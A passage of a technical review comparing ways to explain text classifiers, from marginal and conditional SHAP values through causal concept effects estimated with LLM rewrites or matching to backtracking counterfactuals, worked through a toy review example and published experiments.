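Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, then approximated it with the marginal average because the conditional one is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average should have been the definition. In their view, to measure an input's effect on an algorithm's output, one should set that input and leave the others at their usual distribution. The conditional average also depends on how the kept inputs are associated with the missing ones, so it mixes association with causation.

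Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) take the opposite view in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They treat the conditional average as the target and marginal filling as an approximation that fails when features are related. In a simulation with three features and a linear model, their methods were more accurate than KernelSHAP once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. In a harder simulation with ten features, KernelSHAP's average error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method. They also explained a model that predicts mortgage default. For one customer, the same group of features was the largest influence against default under KernelSHAP and the largest influence towards it under their method.

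These results show how far apart the two versions can be, but not which is right. Aas and colleagues and Janzing and colleagues both tested accuracy, but each group used its own definition of the correct answer. Aas and colleagues measured error as distance from the conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues found the marginal version more accurate in experiments on simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, but their correct answer for a linear model was each coefficient times the feature's deviation from its average, which is the marginal Shapley value.

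Another objection to the marginal version is that it runs the classifier on inputs that never occur. Sarpong and Commey attribute this argument to Aas and colleagues, whereas Chen and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Frye, Feige and Rowat. The objection doesn't apply to the three-word example, where every combination of words makes up at least 5% of reviews, but it is serious for the two features that are always equal. A second algorithm that returned the second feature instead of the first would give the same output on every input that occurs. The conditional version gives the features scores of 0.25 and 0.25 for both algorithms. The marginal version gives 0.5 and 0 for the first algorithm and 0 and 0.5 for the second, but only because it runs them on inputs where the features differ.

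Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who plans to edit one feature and leave the other alone will create such an input, so they need to know what the algorithm will do with it. That information is no use to someone who only wants to know what they can learn about the output from real inputs.

Chen and colleagues settle the matter in the same way, describing marginal scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data. They give an example of each. In the first, they trained a model on loan records to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of the top-ranked features to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This is close to guaranteed for a linear model, because the marginal score is exactly the change this edit makes.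 The experiment mostly shows how much an applicant would lose by following the conditional ranking.

In their second example, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They first fitted a model that tends to use one gene from a related group and leave out the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they gave credit to genes that the model had left out. But marginal scores worked about as well with a model that spreads weight across related genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

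For a text classifier, the marginal side is right about editing and the conditional side is right about prediction. Deleting "refund" will never change the label, so a score of 0.080 for the word would mislead a writer who wanted to change the label. But someone who knows only that a review contains "refund" should expect an average score of 0.80 instead of 0.56.

Conditional scores can also expose proxies for a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, and conditional scores still gave body mass index credit because it is related to features such as waist circumference. A developer who stops a filter from reading the names of regions could use conditional scores to check whether its output still varies with them. Chen and colleagues note that a plain analysis of correlations can find such proxies as well. A conditional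 score can't show that the classifier reads the word, so a published word score is hard to interpret without knowing its value function. Sarpong and Commey want every paper that reports Shapley scores to state which value function it used.

### Gaps in running text

Unlike a review made of three yes-or-no features, real text has an order and a grammar, and all the simple ways of representing a missing word damage them. Deleting words from "plot is fun but confusing" can leave "is but". Masking keeps the positions but fills them with a symbol that doesn't normally appear in the labelled texts used for fine-tuning. Marginal filling copies in words from the same positions in unrelated reviews, which usually produces nonsense.

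For a text of 50 words, about 27% of the coalitions KernelSHAP samples keep five words or fewer. Training on whole reviews doesn't teach a classifier to score five scattered words sensibly, yet KernelSHAP's regression treats these scores the same way as scores for nearly complete text. A word's Shapley value may therefore partly reflect how the classifier reacts to fragments.

One remedy is to fill the gaps with a language model. The software keeps the words in the coalition, has the model propose words that fit the gaps, runs the classifier on several completed texts and averages the scores. The average estimates the conditional value function. Text needs an approach like this because the methods for numerical data don't transfer well. One of the methods from Aas and colleagues averages over training examples that resemble the input on the kept features. Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021)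 acknowledge in a follow-up, *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, that this takes a large dataset when there are many features. With 30 kept words, there would rarely be any close matches.

Replacements that keep the text fluent can still produce a poor ranking of the words. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines "plot is fun but confusing", which a fine-tuned BERT model labelled negative. Lu collected possible rankings of the five words from language researchers and chose the one that did best in a quantitative test. That ranking was "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun", from strongest to weakest support for the negative label. With either random (marginal) or context-based (conditional) replacements, "confusing" and "fun" came out as the most influential words, but "plot" and "but" were often misplaced.

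The replacement words caused the trouble. With "is fun but" kept, one set of replacements gave "practice is fun but brief", which had a negative score of 0.51. Putting "plot" back gave "plot is fun but brief", which scored 0.03. The comparison attributed the whole drop of 0.48 to "plot", although much of it may have come from removing "practice". In another pair, "script is fun but vague" scored 0.82 and "plot is fun but vague" scored 0.71, so "plot" again appeared to count against the negative label. Drawing more replacements averages out some of these distortions, but Lu advises against large samples from the context-based method because they bring in words that fit the sentence less well.

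Lu proposes that a replacement should carry no information about the label, so that the label is as probable given the replacement as it is overall. In practice, the method reweights replacements by how uncertain they leave the label, and Lu reports that this gives more faithful explanations on several language tasks. Chen and Guo's neutral wording was a manual version of the same idea.

Filling the gaps with a language model gives more natural text, while neutral replacements keep other words from influencing a word's score. A language model given "refund" in an otherwise empty review will tend to add complaints, because complaints usually surround that word. The filled text is realistic, but "refund" gets credit for the effect of the complaints. Neutral replacements avoid this but produce less natural text, since real reviews of a bad product are seldom neutral apart from one word. Better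 filling reduces the errors that come from broken text, but someone still has to decide whether a word should get credit for the other words it predicts.

### Counterfactual backgrounds

Marginal filling also requires choosing which reviews to draw from. These reviews, which SHAP users call the background dataset, are usually the training set or a sample of it. Shapley values explain how an input differs from its background, so the choice of background determines which difference they explain.

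Counterfactual SHAP uses this to make scores more helpful to people who want a different outcome. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, consider someone whose loan application a model has rejected. A background of all applicants would compare this person with homeowners and others in quite different circumstances. Counterfactual SHAP first finds a set of inputs that are close to the applicant's but get the opposite decision, and then calculates marginal Shapley values with that set as the background:

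v(S) = E[f(k, G′)], with G′ drawn from the counterfactual inputs.

The method also gives each feature a direction, which is the sign of the counterfactuals' average value minus the applicant's own. A Shapley value alone can show that income matters, but not whether the applicant needs more or less of it.

In the three-word example, every review with a positive label lacks both "dull" and "boring". With any counterfactual background, v therefore stays at 0.1 until one of the two words is restored, and the scores are the same as under deletion: 0.4 for "dull", 0.4 for "boring" and 0 for "refund". The nearest counterfactual keeps "refund", so if the background contains only that counterfactual, the directions are "remove" for "dull" and "boring" and no change for "refund".

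Whether Counterfactual SHAP agrees with deletion depends on the classifier's rule. Suppose a negative review doesn't contain "great", a word that lowers the negative score and appears in all the nearest positive reviews. Deletion can't score the absence of "great". Counterfactual SHAP can, with the direction "add", if the features record whether each word in the vocabulary is present.

Albini and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. For the background, they used the 100 nearest inputs that got the opposite decision. The method did better than other SHAP variants on a measure of how well the scores guide a user towards a different decision, but they designed that measure for the same paper. The models were also tree ensembles on tables of numbers, so the result is weak evidence about text, and it is harder to define which reviews are nearest than which loan applications are.

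Counterfactual Shapley values have a similar name but need a structural causal model. The analyst works out which values of the background variables are consistent with what actually happened and holds them fixed. The value function v(S) is the outcome the equations give when the variables in the coalition S have their actual values and the other variables are set to reference values. The reference values are essential because if the variables outside S followed their equations with the background held fixed, they would keep their actual values, v would be the same for every coalition, and every score would be 0.

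When the variables are the three words and the reference is their absence, this again gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The words determine the classifier's score without noise, so once they are all set, the background has no further influence. The background matters when the analyst also treats the writer's opinion as a variable to set. In a review by a writer with a bad opinion, "dull" would stay after a change to a good opinion if its noise was 0.05, but would disappear if its noise was 0.5. The effect of opinion on this review therefore depends on noise values that nobody observed, and the analyst has to average over those that fit. The method relies on interventions, so it does not backtrack, despite the word "counterfactual".

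## How causal methods measure the effect of a word or a concept

A causal test makes one specified change to a text and measures how much the classifier's score changes, whereas a SHAP score averages a word's effect over many partial versions of the text. The user has to choose the change, but the result is easy to interpret because it describes how the classifier responds to that change.

### Deleting and replacing words

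The simplest change is to delete one word. The leave-one-out effect of word i in a text x is

Δᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

where f is the classifier's score. A positive effect means that the word was raising the score. Measuring every leave-one-out effect in a text of 50 words takes only 51 classifier calls. The table shows the results for the review that contains "dull", "boring" and "refund", along with the effects of deleting two words at once.

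| Words deleted | Negative score afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.9 | 0 |
| "boring" | 0.9 | 0 |
| "refund" | 0.9 | 0 |
| "dull" and "refund" | 0.9 | 0 |
| "boring" and "refund" | 0.9 | 0 |
| "dull" and "boring" | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Deleting one word at a time can't distinguish a word that the classifier ignores from one whose effect another word can replace, so someone who relied on single deletions would conclude that none of the three words mattered. Only deleting "dull" and "boring" together shows that the label depends on them.

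In longer texts, it is hard to know which words to delete together. A fifty-word text has 1,225 pairs of words and 19,600 triples. If a review contains five words that are each enough for a negative label, the score won't change until all five are deleted. A user therefore needs either a guess about which words belong together, such as a list of synonyms, or a search that starts from a different label and looks for the edits that produce it.

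Replacing a word keeps the sentence grammatical, but the result depends on two words. If "the film was dull" becomes "the film was gripping", the change in score combines the effects of removing "dull" and adding "gripping", and a trained classifier's score will probably change more than if "dull" were only deleted. Replacing "dull" with "boring" might not change the score. A replacement effect therefore means little unless the user reports both words.

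### Necessary and sufficient words

A set of words is necessary for a label if deleting those words changes the label. It is sufficient if deleting all the other words leaves the label unchanged. In the example review, "dull" and "boring" are each sufficient for the negative label, but neither is necessary. Together they are necessary and sufficient, while "refund" is neither.

If the classifier instead required both "dull" and "boring" for a score of 0.9, each word would be necessary but not sufficient, and each would have a leave-one-out effect of 0.8. Leave-one-out effects therefore detect necessary words but can completely miss sufficient ones.

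A word can be necessary in one review but not in another. Under the original rule, 45% of reviews contain "dull" and 12.5% contain it without "boring". Deleting "dull" therefore changes the label in about 28% of the reviews that contain it, and its average leave-one-out effect across those reviews is 0.22. But adding "dull" to a review labeled positive always makes the label negative.

### Why a word is often the wrong unit

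Many questions about a classifier concern a property of the text that no single word carries. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) discusses a news commentary on a speech by Donald Trump and asks whether a sentiment classifier is reacting to the politician or to the writer's adjectives. Deleting Trump's name doesn't settle this, because the remaining text still makes it clear whom the article is about, and another classifier could probably still identify him. The writer's view of the politician also influenced the choice of adjectives. Deleting the adjectives measures the effect of those words, but they express only part of the writer's attitude.

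Researchers call such a property a concept. The concept effect is the change in the classifier's score when the concept changes and the text changes with it. The 2021 survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* illustrates this with a classifier that reads clinical notes. A note depends on the doctor's diagnosis and the hospital's writing style. In the survey's notation, X(z) is the note as it would have been under style z, and f(X(z)) is the classifier's output on that note.

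There are two versions of the concept effect. The average version compares all the texts that writers would produce under two values of the concept, c and c′:

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

The individual version starts from an existing text x:

E[f(X) | x, do(C = c′)] − f(x)

The first term is the expected score of the text the same writer would have produced in the same circumstances if the concept had been different.

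Changing one concept may change others, so the analyst also has to decide what stays fixed. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who reports a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In the paper's causal graph, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste. The loss of taste is therefore a confounder and should stay the same when the cough changes. A bad cough can also cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator. The total effect of the cough includes any change in the sore throat, while the direct effect holds the sore throat fixed.

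### The effect of the writer's opinion

In the made-up example, the natural concept is the writer's opinion. Suppose a writer with a bad opinion has written the review with all three words. A word appears when its noise is below 0.8, so each of the three noises must lie somewhere between 0 and 0.8. We now set the opinion to good and keep the noises as they were:

1. "Dull" stays only if its noise is below 0.1, which has probability 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. It disappears with probability 7/8.
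2. The same holds independently for "boring", so both words disappear with probability 7/8 × 7/8 = 49/64, or about 0.77.
3. If both disappear, the negative score falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Otherwise it stays at 0.9.
4. The expected change is −0.8 × 49/64, or about −0.61.

Nobody observed the writer's opinion, and a writer with a good opinion could have produced the same review. But the probability of that is only about 0.2%, so allowing for it leaves the result at −0.61.

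A review that contains "dull" without "boring" has a larger expected change, −0.7, because there is no second word to keep the score up. At least one of the two words appears 96% of the time when the writer's opinion is bad and 19% of the time when it is good, so setting every writer's opinion to good instead of bad changes the average score by 0.8 × (0.19 − 0.96) = −0.616.

In this example, comparing reviews by writers with good and bad opinions would give the same −0.616, because nothing in the model influences the opinion. Such a comparison fails for "refund", which goes with higher scores only because the writer's opinion influences both the word and the score. Real opinions also have causes, so if horror films attract both worse opinions and gloomier vocabulary, comparing good and bad opinions would partly measure the effect of genre.

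This calculation was possible because we know the equations that produce the reviews. For real texts, researchers have to approximate the missing counterfactual.

### Changing the representation instead of the text

When Feder and colleagues developed CausaLM, language models could not reliably change only one concept in a text. CausaLM therefore alters the classifier's internal representation of the text instead. It takes a second copy of BERT and continues its usual training with two additional objectives. The first trains the model to preserve a related concept that should stay fixed. The second is an adversarial objective in which a small classifier learns to detect the concept under study from BERT's representation, while the training adjusts BERT to make this detection fail. Researchers then train one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered copy, and compare their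 outputs on the same texts.

Feder and colleagues tested this on 10,000 product and film reviews, with adjectives as the concept. To get the reference effect, they deleted every adjective, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table". They measured an effect by adding the absolute changes in the probabilities of the two labels and averaging over reviews. An effect of 0.397 means the probability of a positive label moved by about 0.20 on average.

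| Link between adjectives and label in the data | Reference effect | CausaLM | Comparing reviews with and without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 |
| Weak | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 |
| Strong | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 |

CausaLM came close to the reference in all three cases. The last column makes the simple comparison look worse than it is, because that comparison averages the predictions before taking the absolute difference. If adjectives raise the score in some reviews and lower it in others, the changes cancel. The other two columns avoid this by taking absolute differences first. The reference effect comes from deleting words, which Feder and colleagues distinguish from changing the concept behind them. The experiment therefore shows that CausaLM can reproduce the effect of deleting adjectives, but not that it can measure the effect of a writer's attitude.

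Later methods change the representation without retraining BERT. LEACE, for example, calculates a projection that removes all linearly encoded information about a concept, and the rest of the model then runs on the result. Researchers also switch off individual internal features in a similar way. Erasing a concept makes sense for a symptom, which a patient may not have, but it is hard to say what it would mean for a job applicant to have no gender or age. These methods also need access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

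### Rewriting the text or finding a match

Gat and colleagues returned to changing the text itself, using language models to rewrite it. They prompt the model to change a concept to a specified new value while holding the confounders fixed. The review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The difference between the classifier's scores for the two texts estimates the individual concept effect. This works for any classifier that returns probabilities, but a language model has to write at least one new text for every change.

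Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting the text with a language model. It searches a collection of existing texts for one that has the new value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original. The quality of the estimate depends on what the collection contains and how the method measures resemblance. Gat and colleagues measured it with an encoder trained to place a review close to ChatGPT's rewrites of it and to reviews with the same confounders, and further from rewrites that had changed the wrong concept.

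The experiment tested both approaches on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which people had edited one of four concepts: food, service, ambiance or noise. It covered 24 changes, such as service from negative to positive, and five classifiers that predicted star ratings. Three were fine-tuned encoders and two were prompted Llama 2 models. The error in the table averages three measures of the distance between the estimated effect and the effect of the human edit.

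| Method | Error with one counterfactual | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a fine-tuned T5 model | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT, three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random match with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

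Rewriting clearly beat matching. Averaging over ten counterfactuals helped every method, even random matching, so part of that gain comes from reducing noise rather than from finding better counterfactuals. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the collection, the trained encoder's error fell to 0.09. The encoder could select a good counterfactual, but the original collection seldom contained one.

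A second test gave the same ranking. It used tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, and the concepts were the writer's age, gender and job. The average error was 0.39 for rewriting by ChatGPT and 0.59 for matching with the trained encoder. However, GPT-4 wrote the reference counterfactuals, so the comparison favoured methods that rewrite text the way a language model does. CEBaB has a similar bias towards human editing, and its best method, the T5 model, was trained on pairs of reviews and human edits.

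Gat and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for counterfactual methods. They call an explanation order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when its true average effect is larger. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful, while any method that uses only observed data fails in at least one case. The proof assumes that approximate counterfactuals have the same expected prediction as the true intervention. Experiments are needed to check whether a particular language model's rewrites meet that condition.

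### When the true counterfactual is known

Answering that question requires texts whose origins are fully known. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) produced such texts by writing the structural causal model themselves. Its equations set the values of at least eight concepts. GPT-4o, run without random sampling, then writes a text from those values, a persona and a template. The persona and template are background variables, like the noise terms in the equations. To make a counterfactual, the researchers keep all the background variables fixed, set one concept to a new value, recalculate the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

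One example is an interview with a male African American nurse who works in psychiatric care. The department depends on gender and race through this equation, with the result limited to the range 0 to 3:

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

The equation uses 1 for male and 0 for female, 0 for African American, 1 for intensive care and 2 for psychiatric care. With a noise of 0.7, it gives 1.6 for the man, which rounds to 2 (psychiatric care), and 1.1 for the woman, which rounds to 1 (intensive care). Changing the nurse's gender therefore also moves the nurse to intensive care, and the new interview describes work there. A person asked to edit only the nurse's gender would have left the department unchanged.

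LIBERTy covers three tasks: predicting violence against nurses from interviews, diagnosing a disease from a patient's post, and rating job applicants from personal statements. It contains about 3,200 pairs of a text and its counterfactual, and the texts average more than 300 words. Toker and colleagues explained three fine-tuned models (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen 2.5) and two prompted ones (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o). Besides the error used for CEBaB, they measured how often an explanation correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a label's probability. A perfect explanation scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

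| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease task and fine-tuned models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

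Rewriting did worse than every form of matching, the reverse of the CEBaB result, and was no better than guessing at ordering the effects. The choice of prompt explains little of the gap. Toker and colleagues describe the prompt they used, which lets mediators vary, as the best of four. But in their comparison on the job-applicant task, a prompt that held all other concepts fixed did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57. The best matching method had an error of 0.35. The gap may be smaller for the newer models that have replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro.

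Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the references. A language model asked to change a concept edits the text much as a person would, which suits CEBaB. LIBERTy's references also include the knock-on changes that its equations produce, and Gemini could not know those equations. Matching draws on texts from the same process, so its candidates already reflect the links between concepts.

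The three-word review shows why the two kinds of reference can disagree. An editor asked to make the writer's opinion good would almost certainly remove both "dull" and "boring", which changes the score by −0.8. The correct concept effect is −0.61, because in 15 of 64 cases a writer with a good opinion would still have used at least one of those words. LIBERTy measures explanations against the concept effect, which describes how the classifier would respond to what the writer would have written, rather than to the editor's unmistakably positive version.

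The best matching method used a DeBERTa encoder fine-tuned to predict the label, which also gave it an advantage when the model being explained was a fine-tuned DeBERTa. Its error was 0.16 for that model but 0.48 for GPT-4o, not far below the 0.58 for rewriting. Someone explaining a prompted language model can therefore expect much less from matching than the average suggests.

LIBERTy also includes ConceptShap, a method based on Shapley values that treats concepts as the players. For DeBERTa on the disease task, the three concepts with the largest measured effects were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. Fine-tuned matching found all three, while ConceptShap found only dizziness. But ConceptShap divides up a model's predictive performance, not its score for a text, so this result is weak evidence about SHAP scores for words.

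Known counterfactuals also let researchers measure directly how sensitive a classifier is to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that the prompted models reacted less to demographic concepts than the fine-tuned ones did, and suggest that developers had trained this sensitivity out of them. The pattern holds for gender in the nurse interviews, where GPT-4o's predictions changed by 0.59 in total across the labels, compared with 0.74 to 1.31 for the fine-tuned models. For race, however, GPT-4o's change of 0.72 was the largest of the five models. The prompted models had also never seen training data containing LIBERTy's invented links between demographics and outcomes, which alone may explain a weaker response.

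### Causal graphs from chains of rewrites

All these methods require someone to choose the concepts and often to draw the causal graph. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues have the language model under study propose the concepts, and then they infer a graph of how those concepts lead to the model's label. Their graphs run from the text to the concepts the model detects in it and then to the prediction, whereas LIBERTy's start with concepts in the world, which lead to the text and then to the prediction.

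Ordinary texts contain too few combinations of concepts to infer such a graph reliably, so the method creates more. The model rewrites each original text over 11 rounds, changing one concept at a time, and each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next. A causal discovery algorithm then looks for the graph that fits the enlarged collection. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied this method to Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b on three tasks: LIBERTy's disease posts, film reviews, and choosing the better of two answers to a question.

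On the disease posts, the three models proposed different graphs but similar concepts, which matched the symptoms in LIBERTy's equations. On the other two tasks, both the graphs and the concepts differed. The researchers tested the graphs by predicting each concept and each label from its direct causes in the graph. These predictions were more accurate than the average for other sets of concepts in every setting.

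That is modest evidence for a causal claim. The average covers many sets that leave out useful concepts, and a concept can predict a label without affecting it, as "refund" does. Prediction is also easier because the model records which labels each concept supports, so a headache might have the value "supports migraine". Such values would help predict the label even if the model had assigned them after choosing it. The graphs also have arrows but no effect sizes, so they can help in choosing which concepts to test but don't replace the tests.

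### When a rewrite changes too much

The main objection to rewriting is that it changes more than the user intended. Suppose a user asks a language model to remove "dull" from the example review, and the model also drops "boring" because the sentence reads better without it. The score falls by 0.8, and the user wrongly attributes the whole fall to "dull". Averaging over ten rewrites corrects occasional errors of this kind, but not an error that occurs in all ten.

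Gat and colleagues trained small models to recognise each concept and used them to discard rewrites in which a confounder had changed. The filter did not change their matching method's average error on the original collection. When they added faulty rewrites to the collection, the error was 0.58 with the filter and 0.64 without it. They filtered only the rewrites used to train the matching encoder, so this result doesn't show how many of the rewrites used directly as explanations had the same fault.

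Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues check that every rewrite changes the target concept in the intended direction and changes no more than one or two other concepts. If a rewrite fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. But the same model writes the text and identifies the concepts used to check it, so it can repeat a mistake at every stage. The paper acknowledges this and suggests human audits or checks by other models.

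Limiting the number of changed concepts also doesn't separate errors from consequences of the intended change. In LIBERTy's equations for nurses, changing the gender can alter the nurse's licence, department and seniority. A limit of two changed concepts would reject that counterfactual even though it is correct. When Gat and colleagues told GPT-4 that a milder cough might also affect the sore throat, one rewrite eased the sore throat and another left it almost unchanged. Both are plausible, but the estimated effect depends on how often each occurs, and GPT-4 may not produce them at their true frequencies.

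Toker and colleagues had 13 people check LIBERTy's texts. The annotators rated 312 pairs of texts on how plausibly the same person could have written both in parallel worlds, and the average rating was 4.4 out of 5. They could find or infer 94% of the intended concept values, but only 85% in the job applications. In some job application pairs, the concept may have changed in the equations without changing visibly in the text.

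These checks cover either a fixed list of concepts or an overall impression, and a classifier can react to details outside both. In LIBERTy's example, the male nurse is called James, but the female version of the interview gives no name. Toker and colleagues count the missing name as part of the effect of gender, because their causal model includes GPT-4o's writing. If a model dropped the name when rewriting a real interview, that would be an error, and none of the checks on listed concepts would catch it.

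## How backtracking explains a different label

With backtracking, the user starts from a different label and asks which texts could have led to it. An intervention on the label can't be used to find these texts, because it only affects what comes after the label, and the words come before it. Setting the example review's label to positive would leave "dull", "boring" and "refund" unchanged. Under backtracking, a positive label has to come from a different text, which has to come from different background variables.

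von Kügelgen and colleagues present the choice as a dilemma. For something in a deterministic model to have happened differently, either a causal law must have failed or the background must have differed. An intervention overrides a law, while backtracking changes the background. They also cite psychological experiments in which people backtracked more often when a question concerned the causes of an imagined event than when it concerned the effects.

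### Three steps from a label to a text

Let u be the actual background and u* a changed one. P(u) is the probability of the actual background before anyone has seen the review, and the backtracking kernel B(u* | u) gives the probability of each changed background. Multiplying them gives a probability for every pair:

P(u, u*) = P(u) × B(u* | u)

Let T(u) and L(u) be the text and label that the unchanged equations produce from background u. For an actual text x and a supposed label y*, the calculation has three steps:

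1. Cross-world abduction keeps only the pairs that fit both the actual text and the supposed label. P(u, u* | x, y*) equals P(u) × B(u* | u) / c if T(u) = x and L(u*) = y*, and 0 otherwise. The constant c is the total probability of the pairs that remain.
2. Marginalisation adds up the actual backgrounds, leaving a distribution over changed ones: P(u* | x, y*) = Σᵤ P(u, u* | x, y*).
3. Prediction runs each changed background through the equations. The probability that a word is absent is the sum of P(u* | x, y*) over every u* whose text T(u*) lacks the word.

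If the noises are continuous, integrals replace the sums. The standard calculation for an intervention also begins with abduction and ends with prediction, but its middle step replaces an equation. Backtracking keeps all the equations and uses the supposed label as evidence about the changed background.

### The example review with a positive label

In the example, suppose the kernel keeps each of the four background variables at its actual value with probability 0.8 and otherwise redraws it from its prior distribution. Suppose also that the writer's actual opinion is bad. The review contains all three words, so each word's noise lies between 0 and 0.8.

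1. The opinion becomes good only if the kernel redraws it and the new value is good, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. It stays bad with probability 0.9.
2. If the opinion stays bad, a word disappears only if the kernel redraws its noise and the new value is at least 0.8. This has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
3. If the opinion becomes good, a word disappears when its noise is at least 0.1. A kept noise meets this condition with probability 7/8 and a redrawn one with probability 0.9, so the total is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.88.
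4. Before we suppose any label, each word is therefore absent with probability 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.124.
5. A positive label requires both "dull" and "boring" to be absent. The probability of this happening with a bad opinion is 0.9 × 0.04² = 0.00144, and with a good opinion it is 0.1 × 0.88² = 0.07744.
6. Given a positive label, the opinion was therefore good with probability 0.07744 / (0.07744 + 0.00144), or about 0.98. "Dull" and "boring" are certainly absent. "Refund" is absent with probability 0.982 × 0.88 + 0.018 × 0.04, or about 0.865.

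A writer with a bad opinion gets a positive label only if two unlikely changes happen together. A single change of opinion usually removes both words, and usually "refund" as well. Allowing for the small chance that the actual opinion was already good changes these results by less than 0.001.

### From alternative texts to word scores

Backtracking explanations return alternative inputs rather than word scores. Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose choosing the most probable alternative given the new label. In the example, this is a review with none of the three words, which has probability 0.865, compared with 0.135 for the version that keeps "refund".

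They also suggest keeping explanations short by limiting the number of features and requiring the stated change to exceed a probability threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the explanation would include only "dull" and "boring", because adding the absence of "refund" would lower the probability from 1 to 0.865.

The published method closest to a backtracking score was developed to trace the causes of outliers. Budhathoki and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and von Kügelgen and colleagues show that it is a form of backtracking. It keeps the values of some background variables, redraws the others from their prior distribution, and uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the background variables. Applied to reviews, such a method would score the writer's opinion and the noise variables, not the words.

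To compare backtracking with SHAP and causal methods, we therefore need to construct a score, since no published method supplies one. A simple choice is the probability that a word is absent given the new label, minus the probability that it is absent before we suppose a label. The subtraction removes changes that the kernel would have produced anyway. "Dull" and "boring" each score 1 − 0.124 = 0.876, and "refund" scores 0.865 − 0.124 = 0.741.

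These scores measure changes in the probability of words, so they don't add up to a change in the classifier's score. "Refund" scores highly even though the classifier ignores it, because the writer of a positive review would probably have had no reason to mention a refund.

We also can't tell from the 0.741 whether "refund" causes the other words or shares a cause with them. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models with the same background variables give identical backtracking results if each background leads to the same outcome in both models, even when their causal arrows differ. Backtracking therefore requires less causal knowledge than an interventional counterfactual, but the user still has to know how backgrounds lead to texts.

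### Searching for a single alternative

Calculating the whole distribution becomes impractical with many background variables, so some algorithms search for one good alternative instead. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025) describes two such algorithms, which rely on an invertible causal model, in which each input comes from exactly one background. The function F turns a background into the input features, F⁻¹ recovers the background from the features, and h is the classifier.

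Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals, which Kladny and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for the input whose background is closest to the actual one. In the form Fatemi and colleagues give, it solves:

minimise d_U(F⁻¹(x), F⁻¹(x*)) subject to h(x*) = y*

Here x* is the alternative input and d_U measures the distance between backgrounds. A small change in the background can still change many features, so Fatemi and colleagues add a second distance, d_X, between the inputs themselves. Their method, BRACE, solves:

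minimise d_X(x, x*) + λ d_U(u, u*) subject to h(x*) = y*, x = F(u) and x* = F(u*)

In the experiment, d_X adds up the absolute changes in the features, which favours changing only a few, and d_U is the straight-line distance. λ sets the balance between the two. With λ = 0, BRACE finds the nearest input with the new label and ignores causal relations. As λ grows, it approaches Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals.

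BRACE does not require the user to specify a kernel, but choosing the distances d_X and d_U and the weight λ amounts to choosing one. Fatemi and colleagues show that BRACE returns the most probable answer under a kernel proportional to exp(−d_X − λ d_U).

The methods were tested on German credit data, with a logistic regression classifier and linear causal equations. The model rated one applicant, a 24-year-old woman, high-risk. The table shows the changes that would make the model rate her low-risk, with the monthly payment calculated from the loan and its duration.

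| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| Nearest input, ignoring causes | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $124 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

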